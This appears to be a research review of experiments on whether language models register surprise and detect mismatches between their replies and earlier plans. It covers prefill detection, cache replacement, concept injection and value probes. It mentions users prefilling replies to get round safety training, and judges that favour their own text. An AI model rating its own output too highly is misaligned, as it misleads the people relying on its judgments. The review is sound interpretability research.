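The gap grew with model size, from close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters to between 0.1 and 0.4 nats in models with about 70 billion.

The gap also grows during post-training. After supervised fine-tuning, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-3 had lower entropy on its own text than on other models' text when the text was in the assistant's turn, but higher entropy in the other two formats. After the next stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two responses, the gap appeared in all three formats. A final stage of reinforcement learning, with rewards for answers that a program can check, widened it further.

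The first two stages used text from other sources, so a model can acquire the gap without training on its own samples. Asvin G. and Lindsey found this surprising. They suggest that how developers select the training text, or the fact that they train only on the assistant's turns, may matter more.

The same stages also make models more certain in general. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the branching factor, the exponential of the average entropy, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens. When the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2 wrote stories, supervised fine-tuning cut this number by 42.3 per cent and DPO by 20.5 per cent. In the 13-billion version, DPO had the larger effect. Post-training may therefore teach a model to recognise its own writing, or it may only make the model very confident on the narrow kind of text it writes.

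The gap doesn't depend on the assistant's usual voice. When all five models wrote and read as pirates, or all as scientists, each still had its lowest entropy on its own text. Within Llama, entropy was lower when the same persona wrote and read the text, and lowest when that persona was the default assistant.

### The effect of one appended token

To measure how a single token affects the next prediction, Asvin G. and Lindsey started with a fixed context in which the model's prediction had entropy $H$. They appended one token from a chosen rank in that prediction and measured the entropy $H'$ of the prediction that followed. They did this for twenty ranks in each context, from the most likely token to very unlikely ones. The contexts were 20 chat prompts for the chat version of Llama and 50 passages of web text for both the chat and base versions. Because the experimenters picked the appended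 tokens, the effect on $H'$ doesn't depend on the model having selected them.

If $S$ is the surprise of the appended token, a straight line roughly fits the results:

$$\frac{H' - H}{H} \approx a\,\frac{S - H}{H} + \beta$$

The slope $a$ is the strength of the response to excess surprise. The intercept $\beta$ is the relative change in entropy when the token is exactly as surprising as expected. The slope was similar in all three conditions. The intercept was near zero on web text for both versions, but strongly negative on chat prompts.

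Multiplying by $H$ and rearranging gives

$$H' \approx H + a(S - H) + \beta H$$

When $\beta$ is zero, this has the same form as the coin forecaster's correction rule, and the entropy moves part of the way towards the surprise of the latest token. In an invented example, $a$ is 0.2, the old entropy is 2 nats and the token has a surprise of 4 nats. If $\beta$ is zero on web text, the new entropy is 2.4 nats. If $\beta$ is −0.4 on chat prompts, the new entropy is 1.6 nats, because the general drop outweighs the effect of the surprising token. As with the forecaster, the formula can describe a network that never subtracts $H$ from $S$.

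The fit may look better than it is, because both sides of the formula divide by the same $H$. For example, the appended token could have a surprise of 2 nats and the next entropy could be 0.5 nats in two contexts, while the old entropy $H$ is 1 nat in the first and 0.1 nats in the second. The relative excess would then be 1 in the first context and 19 in the second, and the relative change would be −0.5 and +4. These two points lie on a rising line even though surprise and the next entropy are the same in both contexts. Testing twenty tokens in each context reduces this problem but doesn't remove it if a single line is fitted to all the contexts.

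### Chat markers and the drop in entropy

The researchers say they appended the token at the end of the chat prompt, where the reply begins, though the example they print looks more like the middle of a sentence. If their description is right, the context contained none of the model's own writing, so the negative intercept doesn't show that the model recognises its own reply. The intercept also can't stay strongly negative for long, because at −0.4, ordinary tokens would shrink the entropy to less than 1 per cent of its starting value within ten steps.

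Chat formatting is a more likely cause. Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, gave five chat models the same instructions with and without the usual chat template. Without it, the models' output was usually more varied and entropy early in the reply was higher. Meaningless markers in the same layout also reduced variety, as did the plain words "user" and "assistant". Fine-tuning seems to teach a model to produce a narrow range of replies after such a layout, which would lower its entropy before it has written anything.

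### Surprise over longer texts

Yang and colleagues tested the effect of unexpected text over longer stretches. They replaced the first part of a model's output with random tokens and let the model continue. In both base and post-trained models, the branching factor jumped after the random tokens, then fell as the model kept writing.

They also gave models a task, a partial plan and a message from the environment, like one an agent might receive from a tool. The models were less certain after a message that reported a setback or contained random noise than after one that reported the expected progress. The effect was smaller in models with heavier post-training.

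The results of both tests are consistent with a network that responds to surprise in supplied text, but neither test isolates surprise. Random tokens give a model little information about what comes next, and a setback leaves more possible next steps. Either effect could raise entropy even in a network that never compares the text with its predictions.

Long texts written by base models also suggest that the formula for one token is incomplete. If the intercept is zero, entropy should stay roughly level at a sampling temperature of 1 and rise at higher temperatures. Both happened when the base version of Llama continued web text. But *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) found that the entropy of text generated by GPT-2 rises as the text goes on. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) found the same rise in newer base models, with little improvement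 in larger ones. It also found that the models' average surprise on human text stayed stable.

Yang and colleagues usually found a fall instead, but they sampled only from the most likely tokens, which together made up 90 per cent of the probability. This keeps the average surprise below the entropy of the full prediction, so the formula would predict a fall. It doesn't explain the rise in the other two studies.

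### The surprise signal in the residual stream

Surprising tokens could affect entropy without the network containing a signal for surprise, so Asvin G. and Lindsey looked for one in the residual stream at layer 21 of Llama's 80 layers. They grouped the vectors by the surprise of the latest token and averaged each group. The averages lay along a curve in order of surprise, both for the base version on web text and for the chat version on its own replies. Similar curves appeared for the entropy of the model's predictions and for running averages of that entropy.

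To test whether the network uses these signals, they took half the difference between each surprise group's average activation and the overall average, and added it to the activations in layers 0 to 39. Steering towards high surprise raised the entropy of the output, and steering towards low surprise lowered it. This worked with vectors from the chat version's own replies and with vectors from the base version on web text. Output entropy changed by about as much as the surprise value they steered towards.

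Steering along the entropy signal towards values from 0 to 0.93 nats moved the output entropy by only 0.04 nats in chat and 0.06 nats on web text. This makes the surprise result more convincing, because adding a readable signal doesn't always change the output much. However, the entropy test used a larger push than the surprise test and covered only layers 4 to 20, less than half as many layers. The paper also reports no comparison with random vectors of the same size.

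The steering test supports the fourth condition for an error comparison, that later processing uses the signal. It gives less support to the third, that the signal represents the mismatch separately from the prediction and the token. Surprising tokens occur mostly where a model was already uncertain, so their average vectors may partly reflect that uncertainty. The researchers also sorted the vectors by excess surprise, which better separates surprise from earlier uncertainty, but they report steering only with plain surprise. The test also doesn't show whether the signal comes from a stored prediction, which a later position could read only in part, or from a new evaluation of the token.

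### Separate directions for own and foreign text

A model might represent surprise differently in its own text. Asvin G. and Lindsey compared the curves from different conditions using cosine similarity, which is 0 for vectors at right angles. On web text, the chat version's directions for most features were similar to the base version's, with similarities of 0.33 to 0.74. When the chat version processed its own replies, the average similarity to the base version's directions was near zero across the layers.

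That comparison changed the model, the format and the author at once. A control experiment kept the chat version and the conversation format but replaced the assistant's turns with turns written by the much smaller Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct. The directions for Llama's own text and for foreign text were still nearly at right angles. This is the strongest evidence in the paper that Llama processes surprise differently depending on who wrote the text.

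However, the paper's measurements are not all consistent. Another measure, CKA, compares the shapes of two curves regardless of their directions and equals 1 when the shapes are identical. The main text reports CKA values of 0.2 to 0.5 between the base version and the chat version on its own replies, but an appendix reports at least 0.79 for six of the eight features. The appendix also reports cosine similarities between −0.06 and −0.38 at layer 21, so the vectors there partly oppose each other.

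The way the researchers compared the vectors could produce this opposition, and the paper doesn't rule that out. They centred the vectors by subtracting an average, then matched tokens with the same surprise. Suppose the average surprise is 0.2 nats in the model's own replies and 2.5 nats on web text (invented figures). A token with a surprise of 0.9 nats is then above average in the replies and below average on the web. If each set was centred on its own average, the two vectors would point in opposite directions even if the network represented surprise the same way in both. The curves would still have the same shape, as they do in the appendix.

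A better test would be to steer the same model with the vectors from its own text while it processes foreign text, and vice versa. If each set of vectors worked only on its own kind of text, the network would probably have separate signals. If both sets worked equally well on both kinds, the difference in direction would matter much less.

### From simulation to enaction

Asvin G. and Lindsey interpret their results as a shift from simulation to enaction. In a 2022 essay, a writer known as janus described a pretrained language model as a simulator that can continue the words of any character in its training data without being any of them. Post-training concentrates on one character, the assistant, and often rewards its words for their results. Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest that the model may come to treat the assistant's words as its own actions, which become part of its later input.

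Such a model would benefit from recognising when it is acting because it could, for example, keep its predictions narrow to limit the noise from random sampling. On this account, a token's origin matters because training has taught the model to recognise its own writing. This is compatible with the argument that the same tokens produce the same activations, since the model can recognise its writing only from the tokens. It could therefore mistake a good imitation for its own text, or treat an unlikely token it sampled as someone else's.

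Asvin G. and Lindsey also mention a simpler explanation for the lower entropy on a model's own text. Post-training makes a model more confident in the assistant's turn, so its replies contain more unsurprising tokens. These tokens lower its entropy further, through a response to surprise that the base model already has. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* supports part of this explanation by showing that, in the Qwen2.5 family, instruction tuning lowered the entropy of the models' own text and raised their average surprise on human text. If other models' answers also have more excess surprise for a chat model than its own answers do, the response to surprise would be enough to produce the entropy gap, and the model would not need to represent who wrote the text.

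This explanation also fits the OLMo-3 results, because it doesn't require training on the model's own samples. It doesn't explain the separate directions for own and foreign text as well, if they are real. The evidence for enaction would be stronger if the model's own text still lowered entropy after researchers matched it with foreign text for surprise at every token.

### Familiar text and recognised text

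Studies of language models as judges address a similar question. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models better at telling their own text from others' also showed more self-preference, meaning they rated their own text more highly. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) offered another explanation, having found that judges favoured text with low perplexity whether or not they had written it. A judge's own text usually has low perplexity for that judge, so the judge could favour it without recognising it as its own.

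Later results only partly support this. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) sorted outputs into four groups by perplexity. Even in the group with the lowest perplexity, judges favoured their own programming answers, with a ratio of 1.48 (1 means no preference). On health questions, the ratio was only 1.03. Four groups are a coarse control, since a judge's own answers may still have had the lowest perplexity within each group.

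*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that judges scored identical text differently when a label named a different author. Because the text was the same, familiarity can't explain the change. The label is itself supplied text, so the experiment shows that judges respond to a stated author, but it doesn't show that they can recognise an author without being told.

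Self-preference and self-recognition are also less common than the early results suggested. *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (Davidson, Surkov and colleagues, 2024) found no general self-preference across a large group of models. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), most models almost never identified themselves as the author, and they did about as well as chance when asked to pick the author from ten models. A model can therefore process its own text at low entropy and still fail to identify itself as the author.

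Low entropy alone doesn't determine whether Llama answers that it wrote a text. In a follow-up on Llama in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) asked the model whether it had written various one-sentence summaries. It gave the answer "Me" a probability of about 0.85 on its own summaries and a similar probability on summaries from a base model. The probability was near zero for famous texts it had memorised, such as the Declaration of Independence, even though its entropy on them was very low.

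Entropy still seems to play a part in these claims. Across 22 personas, including a librarian and a pirate, the more Llama's entropy on a text exceeded that of the persona that wrote it, the less likely Llama was to claim the text as its own (a correlation of −0.81). G. also steered the model along a direction for the entropy of an upcoming prediction. Steering strongly towards low entropy raised the probability of "Me" to about 0.99, and steering strongly towards high entropy lowered it to about 0.05. This happened for human summaries as well as Llama's own, so steering changed how readily the model claimed a text but didn't make it better at recognising its own.

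The effect depended mostly on the tokens before the summary. Steering only those tokens towards low entropy raised the probability of "Me" for human summaries from 0.16 to 0.71. When G. steered only the summary's own tokens, a strong push in either direction made the model classify its own text as not its own. This suggests that the judgement relies more on a running estimate of uncertainty in the context than on the surprise of each word in the summary.

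### Style and rare words

Style is probably part of how a model recognises its own writing. Given the pirate and scientist tests, a broad difference in voice probably doesn't explain the entropy gap, but two models can still write as pirates in different ways. An experimenter could have another model paraphrase Llama's answers to see whether the gap disappears.

*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment on newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5, but it measured explicit claims of authorship instead of entropy. Anthropic's models were much more likely to say they hadn't written a prefilled passage if another model had paraphrased it. Imitating the tested model's style made detection less likely.

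Token rarity is a more serious problem for the surprise signal, which may partly be a signal for rare words. Adding such a signal might raise entropy because unusual text is harder to continue. In the substitution experiment, the less likely tokens may also have been rarer in general. Asvin G. and Lindsey report no control for this in the main text or appendices, such as a comparison like the one between the two sentences about Lyon.

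This objection applies less to the comparison of own and foreign text. Each of the five models had its lowest entropy on its own text, whereas if one model's answers simply contained more rare words, they should have raised entropy in every model that read them. Rarity could still contribute if each model often used words that were rare for the others.

### Tests on newer models

The models in the main comparisons came out in 2023 and 2024, except for OLMo-3, which came out in 2025. Asvin G. and Lindsey say these models are well behind the current frontier, and they tested for the surprise signal only in Llama. The gap grew with model size and post-training, so it might be larger in current models, but a trend within these older families is weak evidence for that. No other group appears to have repeated the substitution or steering experiments.

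Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, finds that current models can be trained to report several internal quantities, including the entropy of their predictions at an earlier token. One of the training questions is about the probability the model gave to the token that followed a particular word in the conversation. The word can be in the user's turn or the assistant's, so the question applies to both supplied and self-generated text.

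A model could answer this question correctly without having registered the surprise when the token arrived, because it learns to answer through extra training and can look back at the text when asked. The finished prediction is not available at later positions, so the model would have to use an earlier layer's version of it or work out the probability again from the words.

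## Comparing a response with what the model had planned to say

A model can predict more than the next token. If a user asks it to think of a food, it may select pizza while processing the question, several tokens before "pizza" can appear. A reply about haggis would then depart from the plan, even if each word followed naturally from the one before. A plan here is information in the earlier activations about what the reply will contain, and it needn't involve deliberation.

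Later positions may also be able to attend to a plan more easily than to a finished next-token prediction. The model could choose a topic by the middle layers at the end of the user's question, and the keys and values for that choice would stay in the cache for the rest of the conversation. The model could compare its response with the plan at the first word that departs from it, or several hundred tokens later when someone asks about the response.

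There is some evidence that models plan. Asvin G. and Lindsey cite a 2025 case study in which a Claude model chose the rhyme at the end of a line of verse before writing the words leading up to it. They also cite Dong and colleagues (2025), who found that a model's activations during the prompt contained information about how long its reply would be and which answer it would give to a multiple-choice question. Whether the model later checks its reply against such a plan is a separate question.

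### "Bread" and an injected concept

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether Anthropic's Claude models compare a response with what they had planned to say. The experimenter shows the model a sentence, such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly", asks what word it thinks about when it reads the line, and prefills the answer with a random word, such as "bread". The experimenter then asks whether the model meant to say that or whether it was an accident. Models typically reply, correctly, that it was an accident.

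Lindsey then changed the model's activations at the sentence before the prefilled word, without changing the text. To make a vector for "bread", Lindsey recorded the residual stream just before the model answered "Tell me about bread", when it was about to talk about bread, and subtracted the average for a hundred other words. When Lindsey added this vector at the sentence's tokens, Claude Opus 4.1 accepted "bread" as intended. It also made up a reason why the word had come to mind, but then backed away from that reason as too strange.

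The full experiment used 50 random sentence-word pairs, five injection strengths and layers throughout the network. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether each reply disowned the word, and Lindsey called the share of replies that did so the "apology rate". The matching vector lowered this rate, most strongly when Lindsey injected it slightly past the middle layer.

Three controls make the result more convincing. Lindsey injected the vector for an unrelated word to check that the effect depended on a match with the prefilled word, not on interference in general. In the second control, Lindsey injected the matching vector into the user's follow-up question, after the prefilled word, and it had no similar effect. If the vector had only made the model more likely to defend the word "bread", it should have worked there too. Lindsey also checked that the model could still copy out the sentence,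 because a strong injection might have overwritten it.

The study covered nine Claude models, from Haiku 3 to Opus 4.1. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest drop in apologies, and many of the others showed a smaller one. Lindsey used only one or a few prompt templates for each experiment and warns that the results may depend on them. The injection is also unlike anything that happens in a model's training or ordinary use.

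### A stored plan or a fresh guess

As with surprise at "Lyon", the model could rely on something stored earlier or judge "bread" afresh from the words of the sentence. The injection didn't change those words, so it should have made no difference if the model used only them. The result is therefore good evidence that the model uses some stored state.

Like the proposed test with "Lyon", this design changes the earlier state and keeps the token, but the change is much broader. The vector affects every token of the sentence and carries the concept of bread as well as any tendency to say the word. The network could therefore make a fresh judgement from a sentence whose internal representation now includes the concept of bread. The copying test shows that the network could still recover the words after the injection, but not that the middle layers still represented the sentence in the usual way.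 Lindsey accepts that there is a range of possibilities between rereading the raw text and consulting a finished intention.

The experiment also does not show when the comparison happens. Because the injection comes before the prefilled word, it can change how the network processes "bread". The word might then cause a weaker surprise signal at its own position, and the model could use that signal when the user asks about the word. Alternatively, the network might compare the word with the stored plan only after the question.

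The web version of *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) suggests "concordance heads" as a possible mechanism. These attention heads would check whether the word in the reply matches the word the model had been about to say, for example by comparing "Lyon" with a stored prediction. Lindsey did not search for such heads. They could have developed because estimating how likely the text so far is helps a model predict what follows. They may gain a further use in post-training, since some users prefill responses to get around a model's safety training.

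### Settling on a topic before the first word

Asvin G. and Lindsey studied plans in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with eight pairs of questions. One question in each pair leaves the topic open, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting." The other names a topic, such as "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting." The remaining pairs are about sports, chemical elements, art forms, technologies, historical figures, philosophers and inventions.

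Asvin G. and Lindsey sampled 50 replies to each open question at temperature 1, from both the chat version and the base version. In all eight subjects, the chat version repeated its most common topic more often and named fewer different topics. They take this to mean that the chat version commits to a topic before the first word of its reply. The counts alone don't prove this, because a model could begin "One food I find interesting is" without any plan and then give nearly all its probability to the same food each time.

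In their next experiment, the researchers took the first few words of Llama's own reply to the specific question, such as "Haggis is", and prefilled them at the start of its reply to each question. The same words are on-policy after "Describe haggis" and off-policy after "Think of a food", so their general style can't explain a difference between the two conditions. The researchers then let the model continue ten times in each condition and measured its entropy from the 6th to the 300th token.

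In every subject, the chat version had higher entropy when the prefill followed the open question, as expected if the prefill conflicted with a plan. (One sentence in the paper has this reversed, but the chart, its caption and the later discussion match this result.) The base version showed the opposite pattern. Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest that it had no firm plan, so the prefill only narrowed down what the reply could be about.

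Surprise alone might produce the same difference. "Haggis is" is an unlikely way to start an answer to "Think of a food", and Llama's predictions generally become less certain after unlikely tokens. Asvin G. and Lindsey regard the result as consistent with that mechanism. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could test a prefill that is just as unlikely but is about the food Llama usually picks. If entropy rose as much after that prefill, surprise could explain the effect without any conflict with the planned topic.

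### Replacing the cached question

The strongest evidence that the model compares its response with what it had planned to say comes from the experiments on explicit reports. A system prompt stated a 50 per cent chance that researchers had written the beginning of Llama's response. Llama had to answer the user's question, examine its answer for signs of prefilling and end with a verdict of "PREFILLED" or "NOT PREFILLED".

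The researchers then swapped in the cached keys and values of the other question in the pair, without changing the text. In one version, Llama answered "Think of a food" freely and correctly reported no prefill. After the researchers replaced the cached question with "Describe haggis", it reported a prefill that had never happened. They produced a false detection like this in all eight subjects.

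In the other version, they prefilled the reply to the open question with text about haggis, which Llama correctly reported as a prefill. Replacing the cached question with "Describe haggis" suppressed this report. The replacement worked in all five subjects they tried, which were those where a short prefill of 4 to 15 tokens reliably triggered detection (food, sport, chemical elements, art forms and technology). The probability of the verdict "PREFILLED" was between 0.56 and 0.99 before the replacement. Afterwards it was 0.16 for the chemical element and below 0.01 for the others.

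For the food example, the verdicts form this pattern:

| Topic of the reply | Cache from "Think of a food" | Cache from "Describe haggis" |
|---|---|---|
| A food the model chose freely | Not prefilled | Prefilled |
| Haggis, after a prefill | Prefilled | Not prefilled |

The verdict depends on both the reply and the cache. The haggis cache makes a detection more likely when the reply is about another food and less likely when the reply is about haggis. A network could hardly produce this pattern without comparing the two. The pattern is also evidence against the idea that the replacement causes false alarms merely by damaging the cache, since the same kind of replacement removes correct detections.

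The figure of eight out of eight slightly overstates the result, however, because it counts a subject as a success if the replacement worked at any of the starting points the researchers tried. When they made the replacement from the first token of the reply, it worked in five of the eight.

A more serious doubt is that Llama may be comparing its reply with the question rather than with a plan, since the cached keys and values hold both the question and any plan. After the replacement, Llama has in effect received a request to describe haggis and given an answer about another food, so it could classify the answer as prefilled simply because it doesn't fit the question. Likewise, in the five cases of suppression, the replacement makes a strange opening fit the question. The experiment therefore shows a comparison between the reply and something stored at the user's question, but it doesn't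 separate the plan from the question itself.

The original detections seem to suggest that Llama compared the response with a plan, because haggis is a valid answer to "Think of a food". But "Haggis is" is an abrupt start, and Llama may have detected that instead, since the system prompt told it to look for unnatural phrasing. An experimenter could reduce this problem by prefilling "The food I've chosen is haggis", which is phrased to suit the open question and differs from Llama's usual reply only in the food.

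### A comparison made on request

Asvin G. and Lindsey also varied when they replaced the cached question. In the most informative case, they replaced it only after Llama had finished its answer and was starting its self-analysis, at words like "Now let me". The answer's keys and values stayed the same, including any trace of surprise from when its tokens arrived. The replacement could influence only later tokens, yet it still reversed the verdict.

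This result suggests that Llama makes the comparison when it has to judge the reply, rather than simply looking up a mismatch it recorded while writing. But Llama may also have checked the reply as it wrote, and then given more weight to the later check.

The researchers next tested whether the comparison uses the directions in the residual stream that track surprise and entropy. At each layer, they computed what the attention heads read with the original cache and with the replaced one. They split the difference between the two, $\Delta y$, into a part inside the surprise and entropy directions and a part outside them:

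$$\Delta y = P\,\Delta y + (I - P)\,\Delta y$$

$P$ is the projection onto the space those directions span, and $I - P$ keeps everything else. Adding only the part inside this space left Llama's verdict unchanged, while adding only the part outside it had the same effect as replacing the whole cache.

We would expect this if the cache supplies a topic. Checking a response against a plan requires information about which food the model had planned to mention. The surprise directions measure how unlikely a token was, so there is no reason to expect information about a specific food, such as haggis, to lie along them.

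Asvin G. and Lindsey conclude that the comparison doesn't pass through the surprise representation. Their test supports a narrower claim, because it separates what the network reads from the cache but not what it computes afterwards. Llama could read the topic from outside the surprise directions, detect a mismatch with the reply and then write it into those directions. To rule this out, the researchers would have to block the surprise directions at every position after the replacement and see whether the verdict still changed. The surprise directions also make up only a small part of the residual stream, so the rest might well have had the larger effect regardless of what the directions represent. A comparison with a random subspace of the same dimension would help.

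Even so, the late replacement makes it unlikely that the verdict depends mainly on how surprising each token was when the model read it. The model's explanations are a poor guide to what the verdict does depend on. In one sample transcript, Llama's explanation for a correct verdict was that a phrase in its first sentence was slightly too poetic. But the replacement changes verdicts without changing the answer's wording, so the verdict can't depend on style alone.

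### Reading earlier states in an open model

Claude's weights are not public, so outside researchers can't repeat Lindsey's experiments on the same models. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) instead tested whether an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, can access its earlier states. They injected a concept into layers 21 to 42 of its 64 layers while the keys and values for the first exchange of a conversation were being cached. Then they removed the injection and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought in its previous message. The text was the same with and without the injection, so the model could detect the injection only through the cached keys and values.

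With a plain question, the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent. When the prompt also included a document explaining how a transformer could access its earlier states, the injection raised it from 0.8 to 39.9 per cent. On questions with clear factual answers, the probability shifted by less than 0.2 percentage points, so the injection didn't make the model say "yes" to everything. On questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, it shifted by up to 25.8 points, which suggests that the injection also affects answers when the model is unsure.

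The model could sometimes identify the concept as well. Under the best prompt, its choice from a list of nine carried 1.66 bits of information about the injected concept, out of a possible 3.17. It nearly always identified programming correctly but never cats or bread. The signal appeared from about layer 48, peaked near layer 60 and weakened sharply in the last two or three layers. A model may therefore have information about its earlier states that rarely appears in its answers.

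Results in larger models were mixed. Given the explanatory document, Qwen2.5-72B distinguished injected from normal trials with 88.6 per cent accuracy. The same document lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 per cent.

These experiments show that later positions can read an altered earlier state, which the model would need in order to compare a response with a plan. They don't show that it makes this comparison, because the injected concept isn't a plan and the model has no response to check against it.

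Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question whether models that report an injection recognise it as one. They added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept, without any intervention on its activations. Four open models often reported an injection in these trials too, even when told to distinguish an injection from the prompt's influence. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may detect only that something is unusual. They argue that introspection requires a representation of the model's own internal state, and that accurate reports alone can't show that a model has one.

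Their control doesn't transfer neatly to prefilled responses. If the user's sentence were about a bakery, Claude might well have said "bread" anyway, so it would be right to accept the word. In a test for injections, a change in the prompt is meant to mislead the model, but in Lindsey's test it would change the plan itself. An error comparison also requires less than introspection in Singh and colleagues' sense, because the network has to represent the difference between the plan and the reply but not that the plan is its own.

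### How often models notice

A network may register a mismatch and still fail to report it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a tendency in how Gemma 3 27B detects injected concepts. Some features in the model's later layers make it answer "no" by default, and an injection activates earlier features that suppress them. Removing a direction associated with refusing requests raised detection from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent and false detections from 0 to 7.3 per cent.

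Macar and colleagues also tested several training stages of OLMo-3.1-32B. The model began to distinguish injections from normal trials only after DPO. In the closely related OLMo-3, however, the entropy gap had already appeared in the assistant's turn after supervised fine-tuning. This fits Asvin G. and Lindsey's view that explicit reports and changes in entropy depend on different mechanisms, but reporting an injected concept may also differ from reporting a prefilled response.

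Wang and colleagues provide the best figures for prefilled responses in their study of prefill awareness. They asked models to choose between two harmless options, such as indie games and blockbuster games, and kept only the questions that a model answered the same way across seven wordings of the question. They then inserted text arguing for the other option into the model's reasoning, the start of its answer or an earlier turn, and asked the model whether anyone had inserted part of its earlier output.

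According to Wang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9 and 35 per cent of these insertions, depending on where they were, and never reported one in untouched text. With equal numbers of altered and untouched replies, it would be right about 55 to 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Only four of the eight models in this experiment did better than chance.

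Detection depended heavily on how the researchers asked. Opus 4.5 detected 95 per cent of the insertions in its reasoning with the most helpful prompting they tried, but detection was rare when they didn't ask about prefilling. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues replaced assistant turns in ordinary conversations and asked 14 models just to continue. The models almost never mentioned the replacement, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever did.

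When the prefilled turns described seriously harmful actions, Opus 4.5 labelled the turns as not its own 88 per cent of the time. That figure is harder to interpret, because the researchers had no similar conversations written by Opus 4.5 for comparison. The model might label such turns this way even if it had written them.

The low rates in the main test are consistent with a model that compares its response with its plan mostly when asked, as Llama does. The model could also detect mismatches but tend not to report them. The study measured only behaviour, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

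### Plans and freely generated replies

Prefilled responses provide the clearest mismatch because an experimenter can choose a word that the model would almost never have said. But the eight false detections in Llama occurred on replies it had sampled itself, so the comparison can also run on self-generated text, and the experimenters had to supply only the mismatch.

Without interference, a sampled reply usually agrees with the plan because the plan helped to produce it, but sampling can still produce a reply that differs from the plan. Suppose, as an invented example, that 40 of Llama's 50 replies to "Think of a food" are about one dish and the other 10 are about something else. The question's keys and values are the same in all 50 cases, apart from rounding, so any plan stored there is also the same. If Llama compares its reply with that plan, it should give "PREFILLED" a higher probability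 on the 10 unusual replies. The effect might be small if the plan holds several foods with different weights. This test would not require changing the cache, but Asvin G. and Lindsey don't report separate results for usual and unusual replies.

Claude Opus 4.5 made no false detections, but that doesn't answer this question. Wang and colleagues kept only questions where the model's preference was stable, so its untouched replies nearly always matched what it would normally say. Their test therefore contained few, if any, cases in which sampling led the model to an answer it didn't usually give.

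## Errors noticed in the model's own output

A model solving a mathematics problem may write twenty paragraphs before receiving further input from a user or tool. If it makes a mistake in the fifth, any mismatch must be between the model's own states, such as an early prediction that the solution will succeed and a later one that it will fail.

Token surprise would be a poor guide to mistakes in a model's own solution, since an ordinary minus sign can make the solution wrong and an unusual word may be harmless. The relevant prediction is how the whole solution will turn out.

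### A later estimate as the target for an earlier one

The temporal-difference (TD) error is a standard measure of changes in expected success in reinforcement learning, though it is best known from neuroscience. In an experiment described by The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, a light came on before monkeys received juice. At first, their dopamine cells fired more when the juice arrived. After training, the cells fired when the light came on, and their activity dipped if no juice followed. On the TD account, the cells signal changes in expected reward, which the light raises and the missing juice lowers.

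For a language model, the value $V(s_t)$ of a partial solution $s_t$ is the chance that the model will reach the right answer if it carries on from there. The TD error of paragraph $t$ is

$$\delta_t = \gamma V(s_t) - V(s_{t-1})$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount factor so close to 1 in the work below that it makes no practical difference. An invented solution with four paragraphs shows how it works:

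| Point in the solution | Chance of a right answer | TD error |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first paragraph | 0.50 | – |
| After setting up the equation | 0.55 | +0.05 |
| After finding the key substitution | 0.95 | +0.40 |
| After dropping a minus sign | 0.25 | −0.70 |
| After giving a wrong answer | 0 | −0.25 |

When the model drops the minus sign, the new estimate of 0.25 is the target for the earlier estimate of 0.95, even though nobody has marked the answer yet. The four errors add up to −0.50, the difference between the first estimate and the final result.

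A solution's value before a paragraph is the average of its values after all the paragraphs the model might write next. In self-generated text, TD errors therefore average zero, as excess surprise does at temperature 1. Large falls from a high value must also be rare. If the chance of success is 0.95, the model's next paragraph can cut it to 0.25 at most one time in fifteen, because otherwise the chance would have been lower to begin with. Someone editing the solution, however, could insert such a paragraph every time. A mistake that the model makes on every attempt causes almost no TD error, because the earlier value already reflects it.

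TD errors also suggest that a model's own output, and not only supplied text, can test a prediction. Whether a solution is right doesn't depend on the model, so the model's own working can correct an earlier estimate. For example, substituting an answer back into an equation can expose a contradiction the model hadn't computed before, even though it adds no outside fact.

### A probe for changes in expected success

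In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) studied language models, mainly Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. They looked for "neurons", meaning single coordinates of the residual stream, that carry information about the chance of success ("value neurons") or about temporal-difference (TD) errors ("dopamine neurons"). They use these names as analogies and don't claim a biological correspondence.

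To find the value neurons, they trained a probe, a small separate network that reads the residual stream at one layer and estimates success. Training moved each estimate towards the next one, and the last estimate towards 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one. They then removed the coordinates the probe weighted least. With less than 1 per cent of them left, the probe still predicted success from the end of the question about as well as before.

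Those predictions were modestly accurate. They averaged 0.67, where 0.5 is chance, across four models and two sets of questions. Predictions from question length alone scored 0.62. Predictions from value neurons at the end of the response mostly scored above 0.8.

Other studies have found stronger early signals of success. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) predicted whether a small Qwen3 model's code would work before the model wrote any, with a score of 0.88, or 0.84 after removing the linear effect of prompt length. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, 2025) could predict the eventual result after only a few tokens of reasoning. A network may therefore hold an early estimate that could be compared with a later one.

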